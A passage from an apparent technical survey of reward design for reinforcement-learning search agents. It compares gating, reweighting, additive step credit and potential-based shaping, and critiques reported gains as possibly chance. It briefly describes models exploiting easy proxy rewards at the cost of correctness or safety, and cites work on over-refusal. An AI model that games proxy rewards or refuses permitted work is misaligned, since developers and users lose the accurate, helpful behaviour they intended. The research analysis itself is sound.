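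The disagreement remains with all three rewards, including the outcome reward. A scores +1.15 and D scores +0.73 if the program adds the rewards first, but D scores +1.35 and A scores +1.04 if it normalises each reward first.

### Stating which reward comes first

A developer might decide that evidence matters more than economy. According to *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026), a secondary reward overrides the main one when their advantages have opposite signs and the secondary advantage, multiplied by its weight, is larger in magnitude. D's advantage is −1 for evidence and +1.35 for economy, so its total is positive if economy has a weight above 0.74. Safety rules can be overridden in a similar way. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregiving, warns that with separately normalised rewards, a rollout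 that scores 8 for its goal but breaks a safety rule could outrank a safe one that scores 5.

Giving a secondary reward a low weight does not reliably protect the main one, because the secondary reward may be much easier to earn. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. A 1.5B model earned the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Before training, a 7B model exceeded the limit on 85.6% of AIME answers and had an accuracy of 55.4%. Adding the rewards together before normalising them cut the overruns to 2.1% but lowered accuracy to 50.2%. Normalising each reward separately cut the overruns to 0.2% and lowered accuracy to 53.1%. Reducing the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often answers exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25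 clearly increased the overruns.

Search has the same imbalance, because an agent can always skip a search but cannot always find the evidence. This may be why the fixed search penalty in *SAAS* backfired. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises uniform penalties for not distinguishing avoidable searches from required ones.

*GD²PO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) counts a rollout as conflicting if its advantage is positive on one reward and negative on another. By this definition, all four Curious rollouts conflict, since A and B are above average on evidence and below average on economy, and C and D are the reverse. In the paper's tool-use experiments, conflicts faded quickly for some models and lasted longer or peaked later for others. Adding a third reward increased conflict early in training. When the two rewards were for helpfulness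 and harmlessness, conflict persisted throughout training.

*Reconciling Conflicting Signals in LLM Post-Training* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure from combining a correctness check with two signals from a teacher model in mathematics and programming. The three signals disagreed in direction on 79.9% of the tokens for which all three were nonzero. Three signals with random signs would disagree 75% of the time, so this mostly shows that the signals have little in common.

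### Checks that look redundant

An economy reward treats A's third search as waste, while Jin and colleagues interpret it as self-verification. The rollout alone does not show which interpretation is right. *VeriCUA* (2026) faces the same difficulty in training a model to judge whether a computer-using agent has completed its task. If the reward depends only on whether the verdict is correct, a correct verdict receives the same reward with or without a check, and a single attempt does not show whether the check was necessary.

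One solution is to label checks afterwards. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts a step that rechecks earlier reasoning as unsuccessful if the earlier result was already correct. A check can therefore succeed only when there is a mistake to find, but the agent has to decide whether to check before it is clear whether there is one.

Suppose the first passage an agent finds is misleading one time in ten, and another search corrects the error half the time. The extra search changes the answer in only 5% of rollouts, so in hindsight it would be labeled redundant in the other 95%. If training gave +1 for a search that corrected the answer and −1 for a redundant one, the average reward would be −0.9, and the agent would stop making the extra search. Yet that search raises accuracy by five percentage points. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, the extra search is worthwhile whenever the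 penalty for making it is less than 0.05.

The right amount of checking therefore depends on how often the sources are wrong. A checking habit that wastes effort on a clean copy of Wikipedia could be essential in a collection like Yang and colleagues', which contains planted false claims.

*APR* (2026) proposes a compromise for written reasoning. It allows checks while an agent works towards an answer but penalises rechecking once the answer is settled. This makes sense in mathematics, where the model rechecks the same information, but it suits search less well because a new search can find a source that contradicts the settled answer.

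The opposite mistake is to penalize a step too early. Liu, Niu and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether a poor search will make the agent fail, because the agent may recover and still answer correctly.

### Are conflict-free step rewards possible?

For one agent and one fixed final reward, rewards for different decisions that don't conflict are possible in principle. A step's effect on the expected final reward is a single number that already includes the chance that a check will help later, so there is no second reward for it to conflict with.

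But the number depends on what the final reward measures. If it counts only whether the answer is correct, A and D are equally good. If it also requires supporting evidence, A is better. If it penalizes searches, D is better. The same search therefore gets different credit under each choice of reward, and a method can make that choice implicitly. ReasonRAG's discount, for instance, favors shorter routes.

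*SAAS* penalises searches judged unnecessary, whereas *LexiHorizon* rewards extra ones, on the grounds that a search tool sensitive to exact keywords may need several phrasings of a query before it returns the evidence. *SAAS* could therefore penalise A's third search, while *LexiHorizon* could reward it. Both schemes are reasonable, since the first aims to save computation and the second to encourage persistence with a difficult tool.

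Some comparisons seem to need no such choice. Neither C nor D found any evidence, but D made fewer searches, so D ranks above C whatever the weights of the two rewards. *GPDPO* (2026) draws training signals from comparisons of this kind, in which one rollout is at least as good on every reward and better on one. In this group, only C and D can be ranked this way. A and B are identical on both rewards, and the ranking of either against C or D depends on the weights.

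Even ranking D above C assumes that only having evidence and using few searches matter. A developer who wants the agent to attempt a search before answering would count C's failed search in its favour. The developer also has to decide how many extra searches a sourced answer is worth in order to rank A against D.

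## Combining step rewards with the final result

In rollout B, the agent finds Britney Spears's birthplace and then gives the wrong city. A developer who scores both the searches and the answer has to decide whether a step reward can outweigh the outcome when the two conflict. Some methods reward good steps only if the answer is right. Others use the step score to scale the outcome advantage up or down without changing its sign. A third group adds the two scores, so either can outweigh the other.

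The penalty on B's searches is partly noise, so removing it doesn't change the training goal. But if D gets no credit for its correct answer, the agent is trained for something other than accuracy.

### Paying for steps only when the answer is right

The usual name for this rule is gating:

reward = outcome + w × step score, if the answer is right

reward = outcome, if the answer is wrong

HiPRAG's bonus for well-judged searches has this form. If a developer applies it to the Curious group with a bonus of 0.5 for finding the evidence, A earns 1.5, D earns 1, and B and C earn 0. The advantages are +1.35 for A, +0.58 for D and −0.96 for B and C. The bonus ranks A's grounded answer above D's answer from memory, and the gate prevents any wrong answer from outranking a right one.

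But the agent then learns nothing about individual steps from failed rollouts. B's good searches get the same penalty as C's bad one, and groups with only wrong answers, which are common on hard questions, still give no signal.

The gate also preserves only the ranking of rollouts, so a correct rollout can still get a negative advantage. If all four rollouts answer correctly but one lacks evidence, that one gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58, however small w is.

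In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues tested gating, giving the length reward only to correct answers, on the mathematics task described earlier, where lowering the weight of the length reward had done little to protect accuracy. With gating, the 7B model's accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO, and from 53.1% to 57.7% when they normalised each reward separately. The share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2% under GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% with separate normalisation. Lowering the length weight now steadily relaxed the limit, as intended.

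Rewarding short answers only when they are correct works well because a short wrong answer has no value. A good search has value even when the final answer is wrong, so this gating may not work as well for search agents.

### Changing the size of the credit but not its sign

Liu, Chen and colleagues correct the credit separately for searches that led to the evidence, other searches, and the answer. For each token, they compute

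advantage = outcome advantage + 0.2 × |outcome advantage| × coefficient × token weight

The coefficient lies between −1 and +1. It is +0.5 for searches up to and including the one that first returns the gold answer, whether or not the final answer is right. For the final answer, it is +1 if the agent used its evidence correctly and −1 if it had the evidence but answered wrongly. Needless searches and answers from memory have small negative coefficients.

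The token weight lies between 0 and 0.5, so the correction cannot exceed 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the outcome advantage. If the correction is positive, the weight is larger for words the model was unsure about, such as the key term in a query; if negative, it is larger for words the model wrote confidently, such as a wrong year.

The table shows this rule applied to the Curious group at the maximum token weight. The last column shows CW-GRPO, another reweighting method, which is explained below.

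| Decision | Outcome only | Liu, Chen and colleagues | CW-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: two useful searches | +1 | +1.05 | +1.5 |
| A: needless third search | +1 | +0.99 | 0 |
| A: right answer | +1 | +1.10 | +1 |
| B: two useful searches | −1 | −0.95 | −1 |
| B: needless third search | −1 | −1.02 | −1 |
| B: wrong answer | −1 | −1.10 | −1 |
| C: search and wrong answer | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D: right answer from memory | +1 | +0.99 | +1 |

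Type C rollouts keep their original advantage because everything in them failed, so there is no conflict to correct. Liu, Chen and colleagues leave type D rollouts out of the update if the collection does not contain the answer, since answering from memory is legitimate in that case.

Even a correction this small can matter. Under the outcome reward alone, the +1 on A's useful searches and the −1 on B's cancel out. With the correction they become +1.05 and −0.95, which leaves a surplus of 0.10. The correction for useful searches is never negative, so this surplus builds up over many groups.

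All figures below are percentages averaged over the seven benchmarks.

| Measure | 3B, *Search-R1* | 3B, corrected | 30B, *Search-R1* | 30B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 37.4 | 43.1 | 46.3 | 52.6 |
| Questions on which the agent found the gold answer | 45.8 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 71.9 |
| Accuracy when it had found the gold answer | 66.0 | 66.2 | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| Grounded share of right answers | 76.9 | 93.4 | 92.3 | 94.1 |

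The 3B agent improved by finding evidence more often, not by using it better. Much of the gain came from distinguishing useful searches from needless ones. When Liu, Chen and colleagues treated all searches the same, exact match fell to 40.3%. Replacing the token weights with constants lowered it less, to 42.0%.

Their three main runs with the 3B model had a standard deviation of only 0.56 points, but another of their experiments suggests that results vary more than this. Halving the factor of 0.2 gave 43.7%, and halving every coefficient gave 41.2%. Both changes produce exactly the same formula, so the 2.5-point difference must come from chance or from something else in the runs. The 5.7-point gain over *Search-R1* is still larger than that, and the gain with the 30B model is similar.

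A much stronger version of the correction made training collapse. It used a coefficient of −2 for wrong answers given despite the evidence, raised the factor from 0.2 to 0.5, and removed the 0.5 limit on token weights. Within 145 steps, the model's entropy (how widely it spreads probability over possible next words) rose from 0.67 to 6.6. Returning the factor to 0.2 only delayed the collapse.

Liu, Chen and colleagues use this result to justify the 10% limit. However, the wrong answers already had a negative advantage, and the correction made it up to twice as large without changing any signs. The collapse is therefore evidence against heavy extra penalties, but it doesn't show whether a step reward can safely overrule the outcome. The failed run also used a weaker penalty for drifting from the reference model.

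### Two other ways to reweight

CW-GRPO comes from Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*. A judge model marks a search as contributing if it brought in new, relevant evidence and the agent's reasoning was sound. Then

advantage of a search = outcome advantage × its share of the credit × number of searches

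In a correct rollout, the searches that contributed split the credit equally and the others get none. A made three searches, two of which contributed, so each of those two gets 1 × 1/2 × 3 = +1.5. If no search contributed, all of them share the credit equally, so an agent that finds nothing useful and answers correctly from memory still gets full credit for its searches.

In a failed rollout, every search keeps the full penalty. Wang, Xi and colleagues explain that it is often unclear which step caused a failure, since a sensible query may return nothing if the collection lacks the page. This is a good reason not to give unsuccessful searches extra blame, but a weaker one for penalising a search that found the evidence.

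The average exact match rose from 29.9% to 31.4% for an 8B model and from 21.0% to 22.3% for a 1.7B model. The paper's reported gains of 5.0% and 6.3% are relative to the baseline. On the 400-question test set, the gains amount to about five or six more correct answers.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STAMP*, do protect good searches in failed rollouts. They work with long searches on the live web, where 83.5% of the steps in correct rollouts produced no evidence and 7.0% of the steps in incorrect ones did. Their training questions come with a graph of the entities and relations that the agent has to find. A language model checks which of these the documents cited in the final response support. Each supported entity or relation is worth 0.03, and this credit goes to the step that first brought up the document. The rule is

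advantage of a step = outcome advantage + |outcome advantage| × credit

with the credit limited to 0.10 per step. A search that leads to one entity and one relation has a credit of 0.06, so an advantage of +1 becomes +1.06 and an advantage of −1 becomes −0.94.

The credit depends on citations, so it doesn't protect a search that finds the right page if the agent runs out of turns before answering. Liu, Chen and colleagues' rule covers this case because it checks the retrieved text directly.

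Xu, Xu and colleagues added their method to three rewards for the whole rollout, using a 30B model. The figures are the percentages of correct answers before and after they added it.

| Reward for the whole rollout | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | Xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 18.9 → 20.9 | 30.8 → 36.3 | 70 → 73 |
| Right answer and citation rubric | 18.3 → 20.5 | 31.1 → 34.6 | 69 → 71 |
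| Share of entities found | 15.9 → 17.0 | 27.7 → 29.4 | 65 → 65 |

Applying the correction only to rollouts with a positive advantage lowered the scores in the first row to 20.1, 34.0 and 71. Protecting the good searches in failed rollouts therefore seems to help, contrary to the choice made in CW-GRPO.

The results are suspiciously sensitive to the limit on credit. The BrowseComp score was 17.9% with a limit of 0.05 and 16.3% with a limit of 0.15, both below the 18.9% of the agent trained without any correction. Raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.15 changes the advantage of a few steps by at most 5%, so it is hard to see why it would lower the score by 4.6 points. Xu, Xu and colleagues report only one score per setting, so some of the variation may be chance.

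All three reweighting methods multiply the outcome advantage by a factor, so they have no effect on questions where the group is tied, because the advantage there is zero. When Liu, Chen and colleagues finished training their 3B agent, 70% of its groups were still tied, compared with 75% for *Search-R1*.

### Adding step credit to the outcome

Addition can provide a signal in tied groups, and it can reverse the outcome in others. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, compare how much new evidence each rollout found at its first search, then at its second, and so on. This gives each search an advantage of its own, which they add only to the words of the query:

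advantage of a query token = outcome advantage + 0.5 × (tokens in the tool call / tokens in the query) × search advantage

In each of the four rollouts that illustrated MT-GRPO earlier, the agent searches once. A and B find the evidence, while A and D answer correctly. Huang, Hou and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, so each advantage is ±0.87. If the tool call has 20 tokens, 8 of which are the query, the search advantage is multiplied by 0.5 × 20/8 = 1.25.

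| Rollout | Outcome advantage | Added to the query | Total for the query | Rest of the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: finds it, answers correctly | +0.87 | +1.08 | +1.95 | +0.87 |
| B: finds it, answers wrongly | −0.87 | +1.08 | +0.22 | −0.87 |
| C: misses it, answers wrongly | −0.87 | −1.08 | −1.95 | −0.87 |
| D: misses it, answers from memory | +0.87 | −1.08 | −0.22 | +0.87 |

As with MT-GRPO, training encourages B's query but not its answer, and D's answer but not its failed query.

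Whether the sign changes depends on how much of the tool call the query takes up, which has little to do with the quality of the search. The call contains 12 tokens of fixed formatting around the query. If B had written a query of 16 tokens, the call would have 28 tokens, the factor would be 0.875, and the total would be −0.87 + 0.76 = −0.11. In this group, a query that finds the evidence gets a positive total only if it takes up less than half of the call.

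Huang, Hou and colleagues also tried adding the evidence score, with a weight of 0.25, to the reward for the whole rollout. To choose that weight, they recalculated the advantages of saved rollouts. In groups with different outcomes, the bonus reversed only 1.0% to 2.5% of the signs, depending on how they measured evidence. Even a weight of 1 reversed no more than 7.3%. An evidence bonus for the whole rollout thus seldom overrules the outcome when there is one to overrule. In tied groups it determines the whole update, and a smaller weight doesn't make that update smaller. Of 332 tied groups, 49 to 63 gained a signal in this way. (The next section compares the agents that resulted from the two forms of addition.)

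### When an added reward leaves the best strategy unchanged

An added reward, such as a bonus for every search, can change which strategy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, show which additions are safe. The developer assigns each situation a number Φ, its potential, such as the share of the necessary facts that the agent has found so far. The added reward for a step is

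γ × Φ(situation after the step) − Φ(situation before it)

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Ng and colleagues prove that a strategy that is optimal with this addition is also optimal without it, whatever potential the developer chooses. They also prove that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse strategy, unless the developer knows more about the environment.

The reason is easiest to see with γ = 1. In the perfume question, the potential rises from 0 to 0.5 when the agent identifies Spears and to 1 when it finds her birthplace. Each search earns 0.5. The intermediate potentials cancel when the rewards are added up, which leaves

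total added reward = Φ(end) − Φ(start)

All rollouts of a question start from the same situation, so Φ(start) is the same for all of them. For the total to be the same too, Φ(end) must be fixed, normally at zero. The answering step must then take the potential from 1 back to 0, which deducts 1 from the agent's reward. B gains 1 in total from its searches and loses 1 when it answers, so its final reward stays at 0. Without this deduction, B would end with a reward of 1, the same as for a right answer from memory.

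IGPO, PiCA and OASES all use differences of this kind but do not return the potential to a fixed value at the end, so their totals can depend on more than the outcome. In the earlier IGPO example, the agent would keep its total of 0.75 even if it then answered wrongly.

The safe version has no effect in ordinary GRPO. If every rollout receives the same addition, subtracting the group's mean removes it and leaves the advantages unchanged. The addition can make a difference only in an algorithm that credits each step with the rewards that follow it, such as PPO, where it can bring credit forward to the step that made progress.

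Comparing each step within the group, as MT-GRPO and Huang, Hou and colleagues do, breaks the guarantee in another way. Suppose two rollouts end in the same wrong answer, but one finds both facts and the other finds neither. Suppose also that the potential correctly returns to zero at the end, and that the program normalises the rewards separately for each step.

| Step | Rewards: finds both facts | Rewards: finds neither | Advantages after normalising |
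|---|---|---|---|
| First search | +0.5 | 0 | +1 and −1 |
| Second search | +0.5 | 0 | +1 and −1 |
| Answer | −1 | 0 | −1 and +1 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | +1 and −1 |

The deduction for the answer was as large as the rewards for both searches combined, but after normalising it counts only as much as the reward for one search. The totals no longer cancel, and the first rollout comes out ahead.

A developer may well want that result, because the searches in the first rollout were better. The theorem also concerns the best possible strategy, which a language model will not reach in a few hundred training steps. An added reward that violates the condition can still help in practice, but the theorem then doesn't guarantee that it won't steer the agent toward a worse strategy.

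### General methods for conflicting rewards

Several methods deal with conflicts between any two rewards, whether or not one of them is the outcome. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, partly so that success on two rewards counts for more than success on one. With two rollouts, ordinary GRPO gives advantages of ±0.71 whether the better rollout leads on one reward or on both. GDPO gives ±0.71 for a lead on one and ±1.41 for a lead on both. In tool-calling tests averaged over five runs, GDPO raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% for a 1.5B model and from 39.2% to 40.9% for a 3B model.

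Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation also keeps the two cases apart. But when Liu, Dong and colleagues tried this with the 1.5B model, it never learned the required output format.

*GD²PO* removes a rollout from the update if its rewards disagree in sign. It then multiplies the update for the whole question by the share of rollouts that remain. *GPDPO* tries to learn from the discarded rollouts by using pairs in which one rollout is better than the other however the rewards are weighted. It adds a term to the training objective that raises the probability of the better rollout relative to the worse one.

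The table shows the results of applying these methods to the four one-search rollouts, with a weight of 1 for the outcome and 0.5 for finding the evidence. It leaves out GDPO's final rescaling across the training batch.

| Rollout | GDPO | *GD²PO* | Comparisons that *GPDPO* recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: finds it, answers correctly | +1.5 | +0.75 | |
| B: finds it, answers wrongly | −0.5 | discarded | worse than A, better than C |
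| C: misses it, answers wrongly | −1.5 | −0.75 | |
| D: misses it, answers from memory | +0.5 | discarded | worse than A, better than C |

Discarding B protects its good search from blame, but it also means that the agent learns nothing from the wrong answer. *GD²PO* has a milder filter, which keeps a rollout if enough of its advantage survives the cancellation:

consistency = |sum of the weighted advantages| / sum of their absolute values

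For B this is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33, so B remains if the developer sets the threshold below that.

The strict filter depends heavily on which other rollouts are in the group. *GPDPO* kept some responses fixed and enlarged their groups from 4 to 64. This changed 16% of the decisions to keep or discard a response with two rewards, and 27% with three. About a quarter of the discarded responses matched the reference tool calls exactly. The pairwise comparisons avoid this problem because they do not depend on the group's average. But they still apply to whole rollouts, so preferring B to C also makes B's wrong answer more likely.

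Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, work with gradients instead of advantages. A gradient is the direction in which training would change the model's parameters to increase a given reward. If the gradients of two rewards conflict, and one reward has priority, *ORPG* keeps that reward's gradient p and removes from the other gradient s the part that opposes it:

adjusted s = s − (p·s / |p|²) × p

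Suppose p is (1, 0) and s is (−1, 1). Adding them gives (0, 1), which makes no progress on the priority reward. The formula changes s to (0, 1), so the sum becomes (1, 1). The secondary reward can therefore still affect the update but cannot cancel progress on the priority reward. This guarantee holds only for a small step in that direction, before the optimiser makes its own adjustments. The method also requires a separate gradient calculation for each reward.

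When the gradients agree, *ORPG* reduces the influence of the larger one. In tests on helpfulness and safety, this reduction contributed more to the improvement than the rule for conflicts did. In mathematics, where correctness had priority over brevity, *ORPG* had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared. However, its answers to AIME problems averaged 4,613 tokens, compared with 2,255 to 2,541 for GRPO, GDPO and *GD²PO*, so some of its advantage in accuracy may come from enforcing the length limit less strictly.

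### Training the decisions separately

The rewards for searching and answering do not have to compete if they affect different text. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) show how much this can matter in safety training. They wanted a model to consider harmful interpretations of a request in its reasoning and still give a safe answer, so they rewarded harmful content in the reasoning and safety in the answer, two directly opposing goals.

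When they added these rewards and applied the total to the whole output, the reasoning became far more harmful than was useful. This spread to harmless requests and made the answers less helpful. Training was stable when they applied each reward only to its own part of the output. Huang, Hou and colleagues' rule for queries follows the same principle, but it also applies the outcome advantage to the query.

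DeSA, a method from *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025), first trains the agent to search well and then trains it to answer. B's search can earn full credit in the first stage because the answer does not yet affect the reward. The paper reports that the agent finds more of the relevant evidence, has fewer faulty search habits and answers more accurately than the baselines.

The drawback is that the two skills are less directly connected. In the first stage, the agent may learn to collect evidence that it cannot use. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that the developer also has to choose when to switch stages. They list an average exact match of 36.3% for DeSA with a 3B model, below the 43.1% for their own method. But they did not run DeSA in the same setting, so the comparison is weak evidence about which approach is better.

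### Comparisons between the rules that are missing

None of these studies applies gating, reweighting and addition to the same step score with the same model and data. Liu, Chen and colleagues look for the gold answer in the retrieved text, Wang, Xi and colleagues ask a judge, and Xu, Xu and colleagues check citations. A difference between their results could therefore come from the combination method, the step score, the model or the data. Likewise, HiPRAG differs from the reliability method of Sun and colleagues both in having a gate and in how it judges steps.

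The existing experiments don't separate the effect of a correction's size from the effect of letting it change the sign of the total. Liu, Chen and colleagues change the outcome advantage by at most 10%, while the addition in the example above is 125% of it. A fair test would use equally strong corrections and vary only whether the total may cross zero. It would need several runs per setting because the scores above vary a lot for no clear reason.

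Another untested possibility is to reweight the credit in groups with mixed results and add step credit only in tied groups. The outcome would then still determine the sign of the credit in mixed groups, and the agent could still learn from questions it always gets wrong. The studies that introduced GDPO, GD²PO, GPDPO and ORPG tested them on tasks such as tool calling, mathematics and safety, so the methods' gains may not carry over to a search agent whose rewards concern different steps of the same rollout.

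## Do step rewards produce better agents?

Most of the methods described so far beat an agent trained only on final answers, but they differ in several ways, including what they score, how they assign credit, and which model and data they use. In an October 2026 study, Huang, Hou and colleagues kept the model and data fixed and varied only the scoring and credit assignment. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, under 13 reward schemes, each with the same 14,000 questions, five rollouts per question and the same training budget.

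### A controlled comparison

Rewarding an agent for finding evidence requires a record of which evidence each question needs. Huang and colleagues therefore generated their questions from facts recorded in both Wikipedia and Wikidata, and kept the subquestions and supporting passages. The questions take one to four hops. One asks for the dynasty of the father of Burma's ruler from 1171 to 1174, so the agent has to identify the king, then his father, then the father's dynasty. In one rollout, the first search returned passages that establish the first and third of these facts but not the second.

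They tested three signals:

- **Evidence coverage** is the share of subquestions whose supporting passages the agent has retrieved. The Burma search scores 2/3.
- **Coverage with prerequisites** counts a fact only once the agent has also found the facts it depends on. The same search scores 1/3, because nothing yet links the dynasty to the king. If a later search finds the father, the score rises to 1.
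- **Answer match** is 1 once any retrieved document contains the gold answer, and 0 until then.

A search earns credit only if it raises the score above its previous maximum, so retrieving the same passage again earns nothing.

Huang and colleagues used the F1 of the final answer as the outcome reward. In one version of each scheme, they added a quarter of the signal's final score to this reward, which affects everything the agent wrote in that rollout. In the other version, they credited only the words of the query that found the evidence, using the additive formula described in the previous section. For two of the signals, they also shuffled the per-search credit among rollouts that had reached the same step of the same question. This kept the amount of credit the same but often gave it to the wrong search.

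The outcome-only agent averaged an F1 of 51.25 on the seven benchmarks. The other averages were:

| Signal | Bonus for the whole rollout | Credit for each search | Per-search credit, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 | 52.22 |
| Coverage with prerequisites | 52.82 | 52.96 | not tested |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 | 50.39 |

Crediting each search for coverage gave the best result. With this credit, F1 rose by 4.81 points on multi-hop questions but by only 1.23 on single-hop ones, as one would expect if the credit helps an agent chain searches. Average exact match rose from 39.22% to 42.63%, or about 109 more correct answers out of 3,197.

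The gain from per-search credit over a bonus is less certain. It is 1.70 points for coverage and 0.85 for answer match, but only 0.14 for coverage with prerequisites, where exact match is slightly higher with the bonus. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not match the strength of the updates. Per-search credit can exceed the outcome advantage, while the bonus rarely changes that advantage's sign. The shuffled runs are better evidence that placement matters, because they used the same amount of credit and scored 2.12 points lower for coverage and 3.12 lower for answer match.

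### Tied groups

When every rollout in a group gets the same outcome reward, that reward provides no signal. Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue for step rewards because they restore the signal in these tied groups. Huang and colleagues tested this idea by applying per-search credit either only to tied groups or only to groups with different outcomes.

| Groups that receive per-search credit | Coverage, F1 | Answer match, F1 |
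|---|---|---|
| All | 54.34 | 53.51 |
| Only groups with different outcomes | 54.02 | 52.07 |
| Only tied groups | 52.07 | 51.32 |
| None | 51.25 | 51.25 |

Giving credit only in tied groups recovered about a quarter of the gain from coverage and almost none of the gain from answer match. Tied groups made up 43% of a sample from short training runs and 60% of a smaller sample from later in training. But in most of these groups, the rollouts had also found equal amounts of evidence, so the step reward could not separate the rollouts either.

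The larger benefit came from groups with mixed outcomes, where the credit can keep a good search from being penalized for a later mistake, as in rollout B. The comparison is inexact because each restriction also reduces the total credit.

### Finding more evidence without clearly using it better

Huang and colleagues then tested the outcome-only agent and the best agent on 1,200 more questions with annotated evidence. The best agent had higher mean coverage (32.0% versus 27.5%) and searched only slightly more (2.55 searches per question versus 2.45). It found no annotated evidence for 551 questions, compared with 616 for the outcome-only agent, and complete evidence for 167, compared with 142.

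At the same level of coverage, however, the better agent's answers were not consistently more accurate. It found more evidence but did not clearly use it better. This is plausible, since the credit applied only to the words of its queries. Liu, Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in their 3B agent. The comparison is rough because the two agents reached a given level of coverage on different sets of questions.

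Coverage can also reward searches that a reader would consider unnecessary. One question asks where the historian Robert A. Rosenstone has been a professor since 1966. The agent trained on coverage found a passage naming Caltech with its first search, while the outcome-only agent needed three. Although that first passage already contained the answer, the coverage-trained agent searched again and found the annotated passage about his career, which raised coverage from 50% to 100%.

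### How much could be chance

Huang and colleagues report one score per scheme and mention no repeated training, so each score appears to come from a single run. They measure every gain against the same outcome-only run, so if that run scored low by chance, all the gains are too large.

Two of Huang and colleagues' results suggest that differences of about a point can arise by chance. Shuffled credits at a given step add up to roughly zero, so on average they should favour no search over another. Yet one shuffled run scored 0.97 points above the outcome-only agent and the other 0.86 points below it. Huang and colleagues take the first as a sign that coverage helps even when the credit is misplaced, but the second is evidence against this. The two coverage signals differed in only 4% of training rollouts (310 of 7,680), although one changed rollout can affect the credit of others in its group.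 The resulting agents still differed by 1.38 points when credit went to each search. Huang and colleagues conclude that requiring prerequisites hurts per-search credit, but chance could also explain the difference.

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, measured this kind of variation by training a 0.8B model with three different outcome rewards, using three random seeds for each. On the usual seven benchmarks, the best and worst seeds for the same reward differed by 3.0 to 5.2 points of exact match, and the standard deviation between runs was 1.5 to 2.7 points. The 3.4-point gain in exact match from coverage could therefore easily be luck.

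Larger models may vary less. Jayadas and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint using the test questions themselves, which may have affected the spread. Liu, Chen and colleagues reported a standard deviation of only 0.56 points for their 3B agent, and with that spread a gain of 3.4 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Scores with coverage also improved on all seven benchmarks, and correctly placed credit beat shuffled credit for both signals tested, a comparison that does not depend on the outcome-only run.

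### Does this explain the null results of 2025?

Bonuses for evidence failed to help in two earlier experiments, by Jin and colleagues and in *InfoAgent*. Both experiments gave the bonus to the whole rollout, so crediting the wrong steps may partly explain the failures. It cannot fully explain them, because whole-rollout bonuses raised F1 by 1.4 to 1.6 points in the newer study. The bonus for answer match helped there, although it uses nearly the same check as Jin and colleagues' bonus.

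The experiments also differ in other ways:

| | Jin and colleagues | *InfoAgent* | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that can earn the bonus | failed ones | failed ones | all |
| Largest possible bonus | 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 | 0.5 or 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Outcome reward | exact match and format | correctness | F1 |
| Model | 3B and 7B | 14B | 4B |
| Training questions | NQ and HotpotQA | generated, of medium difficulty | generated, one to four hops |
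| Task | short searches of Wikipedia | web research | short searches of Wikipedia |

The first difference may matter most, because it lets a correct answer backed by evidence score higher than a correct one from memory. No one has changed these features one at a time, so the cause of the earlier failures remains uncertain. The gains from whole-rollout bonuses are also so small that they may be partly due to chance.

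### Harder searches on the live web

The agents that Huang and colleagues trained could take only four turns. Two other studies tested step credit on much longer searches.

Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Self-Distilled Policy Optimization for Deep Search Agents*, had a language model collect about five short pieces of evidence for each training question. After a failed rollout, a copy of the agent reads this evidence and the wrong answer, then calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the agent's steps. Their method, SSPO, adjusts the penalty on a step accordingly:

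weight of the penalty = min(probability without the evidence / probability with the evidence, 1.2)

A step that looks more sensible in light of the evidence receives a smaller penalty, and one that looks less sensible receives a penalty up to 20% larger. Correct rollouts keep their ordinary advantage. Because a step's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, small differences compound quickly. If the evidence makes each token of a 300-token step 1% more likely, the penalty falls to about 5% of its original size. The weight therefore often either removes most of the penalty or raises it to around the 20% limit.

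All figures are percentages of correct answers for an 8B model after 100 training steps, except in the first row.

| Training | BrowseComp | GAIA | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 11.7 | 44.8 | 67.2 | 41.2 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 13.6 | 47.3 | 69.8 | 43.6 |
| Imitation, then SSPO | 15.7 | 49.3 | 73.0 | 46.0 |

GAIA tests general assistants, and FRAMES tests factual accuracy and reasoning. SSPO doubled the average gain from reinforcement learning, and its results after 100 steps matched or exceeded those of GRPO after 200. The extra calculation took 6.5% of each training step's time, not counting collecting the evidence.

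The unit of credit seems to matter. On part of BrowseComp, after 50 steps, SSPO scored 14.5%, against 12.8% for GRPO and 11.8% for a version that weighted each token separately. Training the agent to imitate the copy directly also gave 11.8%. Because the copy had the evidence, it needed only 3.5 turns on average instead of 17.7, and the agent trained to imitate it learned to stop too early. Wu, Kuang and colleagues averaged four evaluations of each agent but do not report repeating the training.

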